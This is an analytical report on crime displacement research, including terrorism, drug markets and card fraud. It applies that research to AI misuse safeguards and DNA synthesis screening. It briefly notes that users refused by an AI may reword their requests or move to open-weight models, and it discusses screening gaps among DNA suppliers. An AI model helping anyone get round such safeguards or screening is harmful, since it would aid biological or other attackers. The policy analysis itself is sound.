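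Guerette and Bowers started with more than 200 evaluations and found 102 that tested for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Many included more than one test, for instance for several types of crime, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of them and diffusion in 27 percent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's breakdown by type covers 572 of the observations.

| What could change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
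|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26 percent is the share of observations in which any displacement appeared, not the share of crimes or offenders that moved, so it can't serve as an estimate of how many blocked attackers will switch.

Displacement and diffusion were equally common overall only because nearly half of the observations are about place, the one type for which diffusion was more common. In the other four types combined, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 observations (28 percent) and diffusion in 52 (17 percent). For method alone, displacement appeared in 11 of 49 observations and diffusion in 6. The popular summary that benefits spread at least as often as crime moves therefore applies to neighbouring areas, and it gives little reason to expect the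 same when offenders change tools.

On the other hand, nearly four in five of the examinations of whether offenders changed their methods found no displacement, but the evaluations were generally not well designed to detect it. One exception is a 2004 study by Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield, which tracked how burglars got into houses over time after a scheme restricted access to the backs. After a delay, more of them came in through the front or by other entrances. Despite this displacement, burglary in the area fell substantially.

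The share of the benefit that displacement cancels matters more than how often displacement occurs. Only 13 of the 102 studies had enough data to estimate this share, and only for displacement to other places. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was smaller on average than the reduction in the target area, so the measures still had a net benefit. Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. Eck (1993) found little or no displacement in 91 percent of 33 studies, and Hesseling (1994) found none in 40 percent of 55 studies.

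The data behind these percentages are weak. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, which describes how Guerette and Bowers chose and coded the studies, advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide. The reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations were too poorly designed to support a confident answer.

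The Center's individual case closest to an AI safeguard is from Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud. Researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other likely crimes. Identity checks at AI companies may not have the same result. A stolen cheque is worthless unless someone accepts it, so the Swedish fraudsters had few ways around the new procedures, whereas a person who fails an identity check at one AI company can still try another company or an open-weight model.

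### Reviews of police operations

Guerette and Bowers left out measures that relied mainly on targeted policing. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) covered these in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, a review of 44 studies of police operations in particular areas. For 16 of the studies, they could compare changes in the target area and its surroundings with changes in a control area.

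Some studies allowed several comparisons, so Bowers and colleagues calculated the average effect twice, first using the most favourable comparisons and then the least favourable. With the most favourable, crime fell by about 28 percent in the target areas and 12 percent in the surrounding areas, relative to the control areas. With the least favourable, it fell by about 13 percent and 4 percent, though the 4 percent fall could have been due to chance. Neither calculation showed displacement on average. The benefits are probably somewhat exaggerated, because almost all of the studies were published, and disappointing results are less likely to be published. A statistical correction for missing studies reduced the favourable estimate for target areas from about 28 percent to 17 percent.

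Surrounding areas benefited most consistently when police analysed a local problem and designed a response to it. Operations that mainly added more officers reduced crime in the target area but didn't change it nearby.

*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) partly addresses the common objection that these studies look only a few streets away. The review covers 43 studies of measures in areas larger than a hot spot, which is a street or small cluster of streets with a lot of crime. In the 20 studies that the reviewers could combine statistically, crime fell on average, with no significant displacement or diffusion. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2004) compared property crime in the Australian Capital Territory and the surrounding parts of New South Wales after a 2001 operation against burglary in the Territory. It found no evidence that offenders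 had moved elsewhere or switched to other types of crime.

### Jersey City

Displacement was a secondary question in most of this research. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) summarises an experiment that made it the main question. The researchers chose two small areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one known for street prostitution and the other for drugs and violence. They wanted to study offenders who needed the money, because they assumed such people would feel pressure to keep offending somewhere. The police cracked down in both areas but gave no extra attention to two rings of streets around each.

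Trained observers watched the streets for 20 minutes at a time, more than 6,000 times in all. In the first month, prostitution fell by almost 70 percent in one target area, and drug activity fell by 55 percent in the other. Neither moved into the surrounding streets. Prostitution in those streets fell by between 38 and 64 percent after adjusting for citywide trends, depending on the ring of streets and the period. Drug activity in the surrounding streets also fell, but there had been so little of it that the drop could have been due to chance.

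The researchers also interviewed 98 people the police had arrested. Only about a tenth said they had moved to another area. Most lived near where they worked and felt safer among people they knew. Drug dealers feared the dealers who already controlled other streets. One said of selling outside his or her own territory, "That's how people get themselves killed." The offenders also didn't know where the operation ended, so they could reasonably assume it covered the next street too.

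But it was fairly common for offenders to change their methods. Some prostitutes began arranging to meet clients in advance so they could stay off the street. This is a problem for the main result because observers could count only what they saw on the street. They couldn't tell prostitution that had moved indoors from prostitution that had stopped. Weisburd and colleagues argue that the total probably still fell, and that crime on the street is worse for the public than crime indoors. That may be right, but they didn't measure how much prostitution continued indoors.

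### Bogotá and later experiments

The most important evidence on the other side comes from Bogotá. In 2016 the city government picked 1,919 street segments with moderate to high crime and randomly assigned them to extra police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and rubbish collection, both, or neither. For eight months, patrol time on 756 of them rose from 92 minutes a day to 169. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) used crime records for every street in the city, so it could look for much smaller effects than earlier studies could detect. The median study of hot spot policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Blattman and colleagues believe that even taken together, the earlier studies can't rule out large harmful effects on nearby streets.

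The best estimate was that the programme prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but that reported crime in the city as a whole rose by about 800, or 2 percent, with 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes. The margin of error for the city-wide total includes zero, so this is not good evidence that crime increased. But it appears to rule out a city-wide fall of more than 2 to 3 percent, which would be a small benefit for so much police time.

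These estimates are hard to explain by displacement alone, because they imply that about nine crimes appeared on nearby streets for every one prevented. Offenders don't usually commit nine times as many crimes just because they move. Chance probably accounts for some of the increase. George Mason University's Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP) summarizes the published version in *Micro Places*, and the overall picture is similar. Reported crime fell by 45.6 percent on the 75 segments that received both measures, but there was no evidence that either measure reduced crime by itself. Increases within 250 metres more than offset whatever the patrols deterred.

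In the journal version, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) suggest that crimes with a sustained motive, such as theft, are more likely to move than crimes of passion. This fits rational choice theory, and it would be bad news for safeguards against planned attacks. But the evidence is fragile. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) reanalyses the same data with a different statistical test and finds the opposite, short-range displacement of violent crime but not of property crime.

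Other recent work in Latin America is more encouraging. For six months, police in Medellín increased daily patrols on 384 of 967 hot spots from about an hour to at least 105 minutes. A reanalysis of that trial, *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026), finds large displacement within a kilometre unlikely. In *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, Carvalho and Guerra (2025) studied 3,423 surprise roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, each lasting five or six hours. Violent crime fell by 35 percent in the area around an average roadblock. It rose by 6 percent just after the police left, but a deterrent effect over the next two or three days cancelled out this rise. The researchers found no displacement within 1.5 kilometres.

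Carvalho and Guerra think unpredictability may be crucial. Drivers couldn't tell where the next roadblock would be, so they had no obviously safe place to go. By contrast, Blattman and colleagues cite an experiment in India in which drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads.

CREST's review of studies published up to March 2021 found displacement more often than Guerette and Bowers did. Of the 69 studies that tried to measure it, 38 (55 percent) found some. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Guerette and Bowers counted observations and CREST counted studies, which can each contain several observations. If a study made five observations, each with an independent 26 percent chance of finding displacement, it would have a 78 percent chance of finding it at least once.

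CREST nevertheless concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion found it. This comparison is doubtful because fewer than half as many studies measured diffusion as measured displacement, and researchers may be more inclined to report on diffusion when they have already noticed that crime fell nearby. CREST has better support for its claim that much less is known about changes of method, target, time, offence and offender than about changes of place. It found changes of place in 28 studies and changes of method in only three.

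### How much of this applies to AI misuse?

Crime research gives good reason to reject the assumption that blocked attackers always go elsewhere. The same assumption about burglars was wrong often enough that anyone who makes it about AI users should have to provide evidence. But the research doesn't show that displacement will be low for AI, because several constraints on ordinary offenders are weaker online.

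One of these is distance. A burglar or drug dealer who moves has to travel, learn a new area and perhaps deal with violent competitors. Someone refused by one chatbot can open another in a minute and use it in much the same way. Familiarity probably matters more when the substitute takes skill to use, such as a large open-weight model run on one's own hardware. That is harder than signing up for a website, and some people won't bother.

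Uncertainty about where a measure ends may also be less effective at deterring AI misuse than street crime. In Jersey City, offenders had to risk arrest to find out whether the next street was safe. An AI user can find out what a model refuses by asking it, so hidden monitoring of accounts is more likely than refusals to deter people beyond the subjects it covers.

Many of the offenders in these studies were opportunists, and researchers mostly counted each crime equally, whoever committed it. That makes sense for burglary, where one determined burglar does limited damage, and for some kinds of AI misuse, such as making pornographic fakes of classmates, where a refusal may be enough to end a passing impulse. But an average over thousands of thefts is very weak evidence about the few capable people who matter most for biological weapons.

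Finally, displacement is harder to see. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that researchers can miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or turn to crimes that victims rarely report, and it gives internet fraud as an example of an offence that is hard to detect. Like the observers in Jersey City, an AI company sees only what happens in the area it monitors, which is its own service. If the company detects fewer malicious requests after introducing a classifier, the users may have given up, moved to a competitor or learned to word their requests differently.

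Adapting the weighted displacement quotient to AI would require counts of the same kind of misuse on the guarded model and on the models that blocked users might turn to, as well as a comparison group that the safeguard didn't affect. Competing companies could provide some of these counts by pooling their records. But nobody could count misuse of open-weight models running on private computers, so even a careful study that found no movement between companies could still miss displacement to those models.

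## Do terrorists, weapons programmes and illicit markets switch more than ordinary offenders?

Researchers found signs of displacement in only about a quarter of their tests on ordinary crime, but that average may not apply to the attackers who worry AI companies most. A burglar who meets a good lock can go home, whereas a terrorist group exists to carry out attacks for its cause, and the staff of a government weapons programme are employed solely to develop weapons, under orders.

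The best-studied test of this objection is the introduction of metal detectors in airports in 1973, because researchers can count terrorist attacks of many kinds before and after it. Weapons programmes are secret, so discussion of them relies on argument and a little history. Drug users and card fraudsters also keep wanting the same thing after they lose their usual way of getting it, and the data on them are much better.

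### Metal detectors and hijacking

American authorities caught 15 percent of aircraft hijackers in 1968 and 60 percent in 1972, according to Landes in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*. American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, and over the next four years the authorities caught every hijacker. There were 11 hijackings in those four years, and Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without the new screening.

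Landes counted only hijackings, so he couldn't tell what the would-be hijackers did instead. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler also looked at other kinds of attack. They expected terrorists to behave like anyone else with a limited budget, a theory they set out more fully in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001). In this theory, a group divides its money and people among types of attack so that an extra dollar buys the same expected gain from each. If a government makes one type harder, the group moves resources to the others, which now offer a greater expected gain per dollar. The theory supports Bier's advice to make all attacks harder, for instance by freezing a group's funds.

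Enders and Sandler tested this with quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks (those involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of all types, so it can capture the effect of a fall in hijackings on kidnappings. Each policy is a variable that changes from 0 to 1 in the quarter the policy begins, and its coefficient is the estimated change in the number of attacks.

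Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings. They later estimated that hijackings fell by just over 12 a quarter, while other hostage-taking rose by about 4 incidents a quarter at first and by just over 5 in the long run. If these estimates are right, additional hostage-taking replaced between a third and two fifths of the prevented hijackings. If the two kinds of attack were equally harmful, d × h in the formula for net effect would be roughly 0.33 to 0.42.

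Updated estimates suggest that metal detectors in airports made terrorism deadlier. Hijackings before 2001 usually caused few casualties, but after the detectors were introduced, attacks that killed or injured someone rose by about 9 a quarter, and by about 12 in the long run. The results for American embassies are similar. Fortification reduced sieges and other attacks on the buildings, which seldom hurt anyone, but assassinations of diplomats outside them then rose.

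But it is far from certain that metal detectors caused the extra casualties. The variable for metal detectors stays at 1 from 1973 onwards, so its estimated effect includes any lasting change in terrorism after that date that nothing else in the model explains. Airports in many countries adopted the detectors at about the same time, which left no good comparison group. If terrorists became more willing to kill during the 1970s for other reasons, that change could easily look like displacement in the model.

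A second problem is that most hijackers weren't terrorists. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) uses detailed information on 828 hijacking attempts before 1986. The hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands in only 123 of them. Many of the others wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. A fall of 12 hijackings a quarter is 48 a year, which would exceed all 123 terrorist attempts in less than three years. The databases define terrorism differently, so the comparison is rough, but metal detectors probably prevented many hijackings by people who would never have turned to assassination. Dividing the extra hostage-taking by the missing hijackings therefore doesn't show how often terrorists switched. The true share could be much higher than two fifths, or the extra hostage-taking could have had another cause.

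### Did metal detectors deter terrorists at all?

Dugan and colleagues also estimated how metal detectors and police at checkpoints affected the time until the next hijacking attempt. After adjusting for the general trend, they found that the rate of non-terrorist attempts fell by about 63 percent. The rate of terrorist attempts fell by about 47 percent, but there were so few that the drop could have been due to chance. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists.

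The difference between terrorists and other hijackers is only weak evidence that committed attackers respond differently. The margin of error for terrorists runs from a fall of 76 percent to a rise of 17 percent, which includes the estimate for other hijackers. The measures may have deterred terrorists almost as much as other hijackers, or not at all. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference only weakly supports their hypothesis.

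Dugan and colleagues also found that several successful hijackings in quick succession led to more attempts. An earlier study by Holden, which they describe, estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States prompted an average of two further attempts. Stopping one hijacker can therefore prevent others from trying, and researchers can easily overlook this benefit if they ask only where the first hijacker went. But Dugan and colleagues did not find that successful terrorist hijackings led to more attempts.

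*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), seems at first to show complete displacement. The reviewers searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a policy well enough to include. In the combined results on airport security, hijackings fell by an average of 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by 6.75, so the overall effect was close to zero.

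However, Lum and colleagues warn that this calculation is only an illustration. The 6.75 figure is an average across overlapping categories, such as assassinations and attacks that killed someone, so it isn't the number of additional attacks. Some studies also counted attacks by month and others by quarter. Enders and Sandler wrote or co-wrote three of the seven studies, using much the same data, so the agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

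### Later research on terrorism

Henda Hsu and Robert Apel later re-examined metal detectors using a different source, the Global Terrorism Database, which includes domestic as well as transnational attacks. They followed only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. This tests displacement better than counting all terrorist attacks, because these groups had lost an option they were known to use.

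Hsu and Apel found that some alternative attacks, targets and weapons became more common, as Enders and Sandler would predict. They also found diffusion of benefits, a fall in attacks that the change didn't directly prevent, which the simple budget theory doesn't predict. A group that can no longer hijack aircraft may lose publicity, recruits or confidence, and then carry out fewer attacks of other kinds. The database starts in 1970, so Hsu and Apel had only about three years of attacks from before the change, and its effects are hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

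Other studies give more reason to doubt that terrorists always switch. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, found that three measures that make attacks harder to carry out worked, in most cases without displacing attackers to other weapons, targets or types of attack. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, found no support for the common belief that better security inside the United States after September 2001 pushed terrorists towards American targets abroad. A thesis, *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits into Evaluations of Counterterrorism*, also found no evidence that government action displaced attacks by animal-rights and environmental extremists.

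Even if attacks don't increase elsewhere, the remaining ones can become worse. Research summarised by the University of Maryland found that fatal attacks on American targets abroad increased by 18 percent after September 2001, even excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. Attacks on other countries' targets showed no significant change, which makes a general rise in violence a less likely explanation. However, Hsu and McDowall found that attacks on the aviation and diplomatic targets the United States had protected did not become deadlier, according to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?*.

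Attackers can also switch to something less harmful. After Israel built its barrier in the West Bank, suicide bombings fell with little apparent displacement. In some places terrorists adapted by committing more opportunistic attacks, which took less planning.

The evidence on terrorism therefore only partly supports the objection. Some groups switch, occasionally to something worse, but researchers have repeatedly looked for displacement and not found it. They might have missed some because these databases record attacks, so a group that spends two years on a new plan and then gets caught can look the same as a group that gave up.

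### State weapons programmes

A government weapons programme has more money and patience than almost any terrorist group, and it may be able to afford several weapons at once. *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum signed with the initials ASB, considers how such a programme might react when defenders find a vaccine or treatment for one of its weapons.

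The programme might switch to a different weapon or escalate, which means modifying the original weapon until the countermeasure no longer works. ASB adds in a footnote that escalation can still leave the defenders better off, because the extra requirement limits the modified weapon's design.

Defenders can also draw attention to a threat by starting work on a countermeasure to a weapon the adversary had ignored, since the adversary may take their interest as a sign that the weapon is worth developing. This does the most harm when the defenders fail to find a countermeasure. ASB gives a hypothetical example of ten possible attacks, nine of which defenders could counter quickly in an emergency and one that they could never counter. If nobody knows which one that is, an adversary who picks at random has a 10 percent chance of choosing it. If the defenders research all ten in advance and the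 results become known, the adversary can be certain of choosing it.

That example assumes that the adversary learns the results and that the defenders could have dealt with the other nine attacks at short notice. If an emergency countermeasure would take a year, having nine ready might be worth the risk.

ASB also describes a reaction that helps the defender. If a government is developing two weapons and defenders find a countermeasure to one, the whole programme may seem less worthwhile, and the government may abandon both. Better methods of tracing an attack to its source could have a similar effect on governments that want weapons for sabotage or assassination, because they rely on not being identified. Such methods would do less to discourage a government that wants to deter its enemies by letting them know about its weapons.

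An adversary's most likely reaction depends on how flexible it is. ASB has a "vague impression" that many Soviet weapons scientists specialised in a single microbe. If so, they would respond to a countermeasure by looking for a way around it rather than switching microbes, especially if established teams could protect their budgets. One commenter on ASB's post replied that switching is almost certainly much easier, since a programme can choose another existing weapon and retrain its staff. Another pointed out that a programme's leaders may want to switch while the scientists who would lose their funding do not. The first commenter eventually agreed that their claim had been too sweeping, and noted that the Soviet programme had stockpiled many agents and modified some of them.

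Another comment on the post questions whether adaptable programmes are the right adversary to plan for. Defenders may also face many uncoordinated attackers who each act once. Such an attacker may get past a countermeasure on the first attempt, through luck or an unusual choice of weapon, but if he fails he may not have the money, time or freedom to try again. A narrow countermeasure is useful against him if it happens to cover his plan, but it is much less useful against a large programme with several plans.

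Nobody in the discussion offers evidence of how often programmes have reacted in each way. One country's history can show that both switching and escalation are possible, but not which is more common. ASB advises being wary of narrow countermeasures and looking for broad ones that work against many weapons. This advice is sensible whichever reaction is more common, because an adversary gains less by switching or escalating against a broad measure.

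### Painkillers and heroin

Illegal markets show more clearly what happens when demand persists. In August 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, replaced the original pill with one that was harder to misuse. Like an AI safeguard, the change was meant to obstruct the minority who misused a product that millions of people used legitimately.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula, 2018) compared American states. The new pill reached every state at the same time, but it had the most effect where people had often misused the old one. If it caused people to switch, deaths from other drugs should have risen fastest there.

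The study found that OxyContin misuse fell more in the states where it had been most common, and that heroin deaths rose more there immediately after the pill's reformulation. The working-paper version attributes as much as 80 percent of the subsequent threefold increase in heroin deaths to the new pill. The timing makes other explanations for the larger rise in these states less convincing, though it doesn't rule them out.

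In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change, and that each opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Measured in deaths, d × h was therefore about 1. Heroin is more dangerous than OxyContin, so this could have happened even if only a minority of the people who had misused OxyContin switched to heroin and the rest stopped.

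The new pill kept OxyContin misuse lower but did not lastingly reduce deaths. Powell and Pacula (2021) found that total overdose deaths eventually grew faster in the states most exposed to the change. They argue that it enlarged the illegal market, which then moved on to even more dangerous drugs. A company that tracked only misuse of the new pill would have missed this harm.

### A disrupted drug supply

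Methamphetamine producers had to find a substitute when, in May 1995, the US government shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the drug's ingredients nationwide. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked prices, purity, hospital admissions and arrests before and after the shutdown, mostly in California.

The effects were large at first. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55 percent. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their old levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce.

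The two companies were a chokepoint for only a few months. Producers still needed the ingredients but could get them from other suppliers, so the government had blocked one source without blocking the step of obtaining them.

A temporary gain can still be worthwhile. If hospital admissions fell by half and then rose steadily back to their earlier level over 18 months, the shutdown prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. Whether that justifies the effort depends on its cost and on whether the authorities could repeat it. There was no comparison state that kept its supply, so the estimates rest on the assumption that nothing else disrupted the market at the same time. That assumption is fairly plausible because the changes were so sudden.

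### Chip-and-PIN cards

Britain replaced signatures with chip-and-PIN cards in most shops between 2004 and 2006, so a thief with a stolen card needed its four-digit number to use it at a till. The evidence on what followed comes from the card industry's annual figures for fraud losses. It is weaker than the evidence on drugs because no group of British cardholders kept the old system for comparison.

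| Losses on British cards | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and stolen cards | £115m | £69m | £54m | £44m |
| Remote purchases | £151m | £213m | £328m | £227m |
| All card fraud | £505m | £427m | £610m | £365m |

Losses from lost and stolen cards fell throughout the period. Fraud in remote purchases, where the buyer doesn't present the card in a shop, more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Total losses fell by about 15 percent in the first two years, but by 2008 they were a fifth higher than before the change.

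Displacement can't explain all of the rise in remote fraud, which grew by about £177 million between 2004 and 2008 while losses from lost and stolen cards fell by only £61 million. Online shopping was growing quickly, and remote fraud would have grown with it even if every shop had kept using signatures. The figures are consistent with some criminals switching, but we can't tell from them how many did.

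The total then fell by 40 percent in two years. Banks and retailers had been adding protections for remote purchases, and by 2010 losses were well below their 2004 level. Someone evaluating chip-and-PIN would have seen a modest success in 2006 and a failure in 2008, and in either year would have missed that fraud was easier to reduce once fewer good alternatives were left.

### When people switch

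A strong motive makes people look for an alternative, but they may not find one. Swedish cheque fraudsters and British card thieves both wanted money, but researchers found no sign that the Swedish fraudsters switched. The British thieves had a close substitute because they could still use the same card details for remote purchases. People who misused OxyContin also had a close substitute, another drug that satisfied the same craving.

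How much people have to learn also helps explain why some switch faster than others. Opioid users needed little new skill to take heroin, and deaths rose within a month. Methamphetamine producers had to find and trust new suppliers, which took longer. A scientist who has spent a career on one microbe may need years to become as skilled with another, so switching can be slow even for a well-funded programme.

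Time is the fourth condition. Enders and Sandler's estimates of displacement were larger in the long run than in the first quarter, and British card fraud took more than two years to exceed its old level. Studies that end soon after a measure begins will therefore tend to underestimate switching. But the British case shows that defenders can use the delay, and an attacker who acts only once may have no time to switch.

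Even a strongly motivated offender can't switch without a good substitute, and one with little motive may not switch even when an excellent substitute exists. This may explain why research on terrorism has produced mixed results. Terrorists generally have the motive, and many have the organisation to try something new. Fahey and her co-authors found that organisational resources distinguish terrorist hijackings from other hijackings. But groups differ in what else they know how to do, and some alternatives serve their purposes badly, so commitment alone is a poor predictor of displacement.

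## Which barriers outside the AI model does a biological attacker still face?

If an AI model refuses to help a biological attacker, he may find advice elsewhere, but advice is only part of what he needs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that pathogens and toxins can already cause harm without AI. It recommends that policymakers first work out in general terms how biological harm occurs, then choose measures that intervene at several points in the process.

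A biological attacker needs information, materials and practical skill, and has to avoid detection long enough to finish. Most biological knowledge and supplies are dual-use, so strict controls on all of them would hold back medicine and research. Analysts therefore look for chokepoints, where a strict check has little effect on the rest of biology. A check on a physical step also applies to everyone who reaches it, including someone who got advice from an open-weight model on their own computer.

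Practical skill is still a barrier, although governments can't ration it. In August 2026, the journal *Science* published an experiment in which AI models designed new viruses that infect bacteria. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that elite scientists with excellent equipment did this work, and they had to design, test and improve hundreds of viruses to find the right ones. Guerra thinks AI models can't yet design viruses that infect people. But if more of a model's designs worked, creating viruses with it would take much less time and effort. AI agents, which can operate other software on a person's behalf, might also reduce the expertise required.

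### RAND's nine measures and six kinds of attacker

Guerra is also the lead author of an August 2026 RAND report on preventing AI-assisted biological attacks. Its main argument is that no single safeguard is enough, because different measures stop different attackers. The report proposes nine overlapping measures in four classes, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) lists the aims of these measures as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring people from trying. The list doesn't include practical skill, perhaps because no policy can take it away from people who have it.

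The RAND team sorted attackers into six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose research in AI and the life sciences is close to America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but it mostly won't stop a state programme, so defenders have to deter the state instead. Groups with a strong ideology tend to be fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

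This fits Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain model, in which a difficult step rules out the weakest actors first. It also suggests that AI safeguards should help most against people with few other sources of help and least against governments with their own scientists, because a refusal works by cutting off information. The most worrying attacker may be a group with money, which makes it harder to block, and an ideology, which makes it harder to deter.

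Guerra describes two ways to deter an attack. One is to detect an outbreak early and trace an engineered pathogen to its source, so that anyone planning an attack expects to be caught. The other, deterrence by denial, is to convince attackers that a rapid response would keep the damage small. This works only if attackers know about the response, so Guerra wants governments to demonstrate it by containing natural outbreaks quickly.

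These two kinds of deterrence probably work on different attackers. The risk of being traced matters to a government that wants to hide its role, but not much to a group that plans to claim responsibility. Such a group might care more about denial, because its attack fails if doctors contain the outbreak within days. In Bier's model of attackers with an opportunity cost, denial makes the attack worth less to them, and some give up.

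RAND's report covers only events at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic and focuses on preventing a release. If its measures led a group to abandon a pandemic weapon and attempt a much smaller attack, that would be a success by the report's standard. It would usually reduce expected harm too, because the smaller attack would do far less damage. But the report's conclusions don't show whether the same measures would reduce smaller attacks.

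ScholarPeer also reports that the hardest of the nine measures would take more than four years to build, and that several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. It proposes what to build but doesn't test how well the measures work together. Its claim that lone attackers are easier to block is plausible, but it is a judgement based on very little evidence about such attackers.

### What DNA screening checks

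Guerra calls the sale of made-to-order DNA a physical chokepoint. A researcher can send a digital genetic sequence to a company, which makes the matching DNA or RNA and ships it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe this step as the key point where suppliers can intercept misuse.

Companies worry about this step because scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't vetted the order properly. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how private organisations then developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily, several years before the government issued any guidance.

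The company screens both the ordered sequence and the customer. It compares the sequence with a database of known sequences of concern, most of which come from dangerous organisms, and the software flags the order if the closest match is one of these. It also checks whether the customer is a legitimate researcher. *Beyond sequence similarity*, which examines the limits of sequence matching, describes the customer check as an independent safeguard but not a substitute for checking the sequence. Guerra would also require companies to keep a record of every order so that investigators could trace it later.

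The software often flags harmless orders. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, the most prominent program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34 percent of results wrongly indicated a similarity to something dangerous. Even a far lower error rate would be a problem, because malicious orders are so rare. If one order in 100,000 were malicious, and the software flagged it along with 1 percent of the harmless ones, the company would have about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Staff who know nothing about their customers would struggle to tell which flag matters, so checking both the sequence and the customer works much better than checking either alone.

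### Where the law requires screening

The United States began with voluntary screening guidance in 2010. A 2024 federal framework made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

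The replacement DNA screening policy was still pending in March 2026. It had been published by 23 November, when Newsroom America listed a technology policy round-up that mentioned it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the new system is workable for federally funded science, but that Congress must close the gap for everyone else. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require private-sector screening. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to do so, but warn that Congress is passing very few laws.

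Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a much stricter law in December 2025. It would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
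|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy for government-funded research | Researchers with federal funding |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Nobody |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet under the proposal |

The American rule affects attackers only indirectly. An attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the rule doesn't apply to him. But a supplier must screen orders if it wants to sell to scientists who have grants, and if it screens all its orders, it will also screen his.

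This effect could extend abroad because customers in the United States buy around 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business have to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

### Changing supplier

The value of screening half of the world's orders depends on how a malicious customer chooses a supplier. Guerra argues that access controls won't work if they cover only half the globe. Covering half of the orders would give roughly an even chance of checking a customer who chose a supplier without thinking about screening, but it might not affect one who deliberately looked for a supplier that didn't screen. Bier's example of smugglers who move to the unscreened ports follows the same logic.

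Screening of nucleic acid orders is far from universal. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) use a map of more than 700 known suppliers and find that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The largest suppliers also handle many more orders than the smallest, so the share of companies that screen is a poor guide to the share of orders screened. According to Mehta and Hopkins, major suppliers commonly screened by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent. Zakaria and colleagues think the gaps often exist because governments haven't considered the issue, not because anyone opposes screening. If so, the gaps may be easier to close than they would be if companies were resisting.

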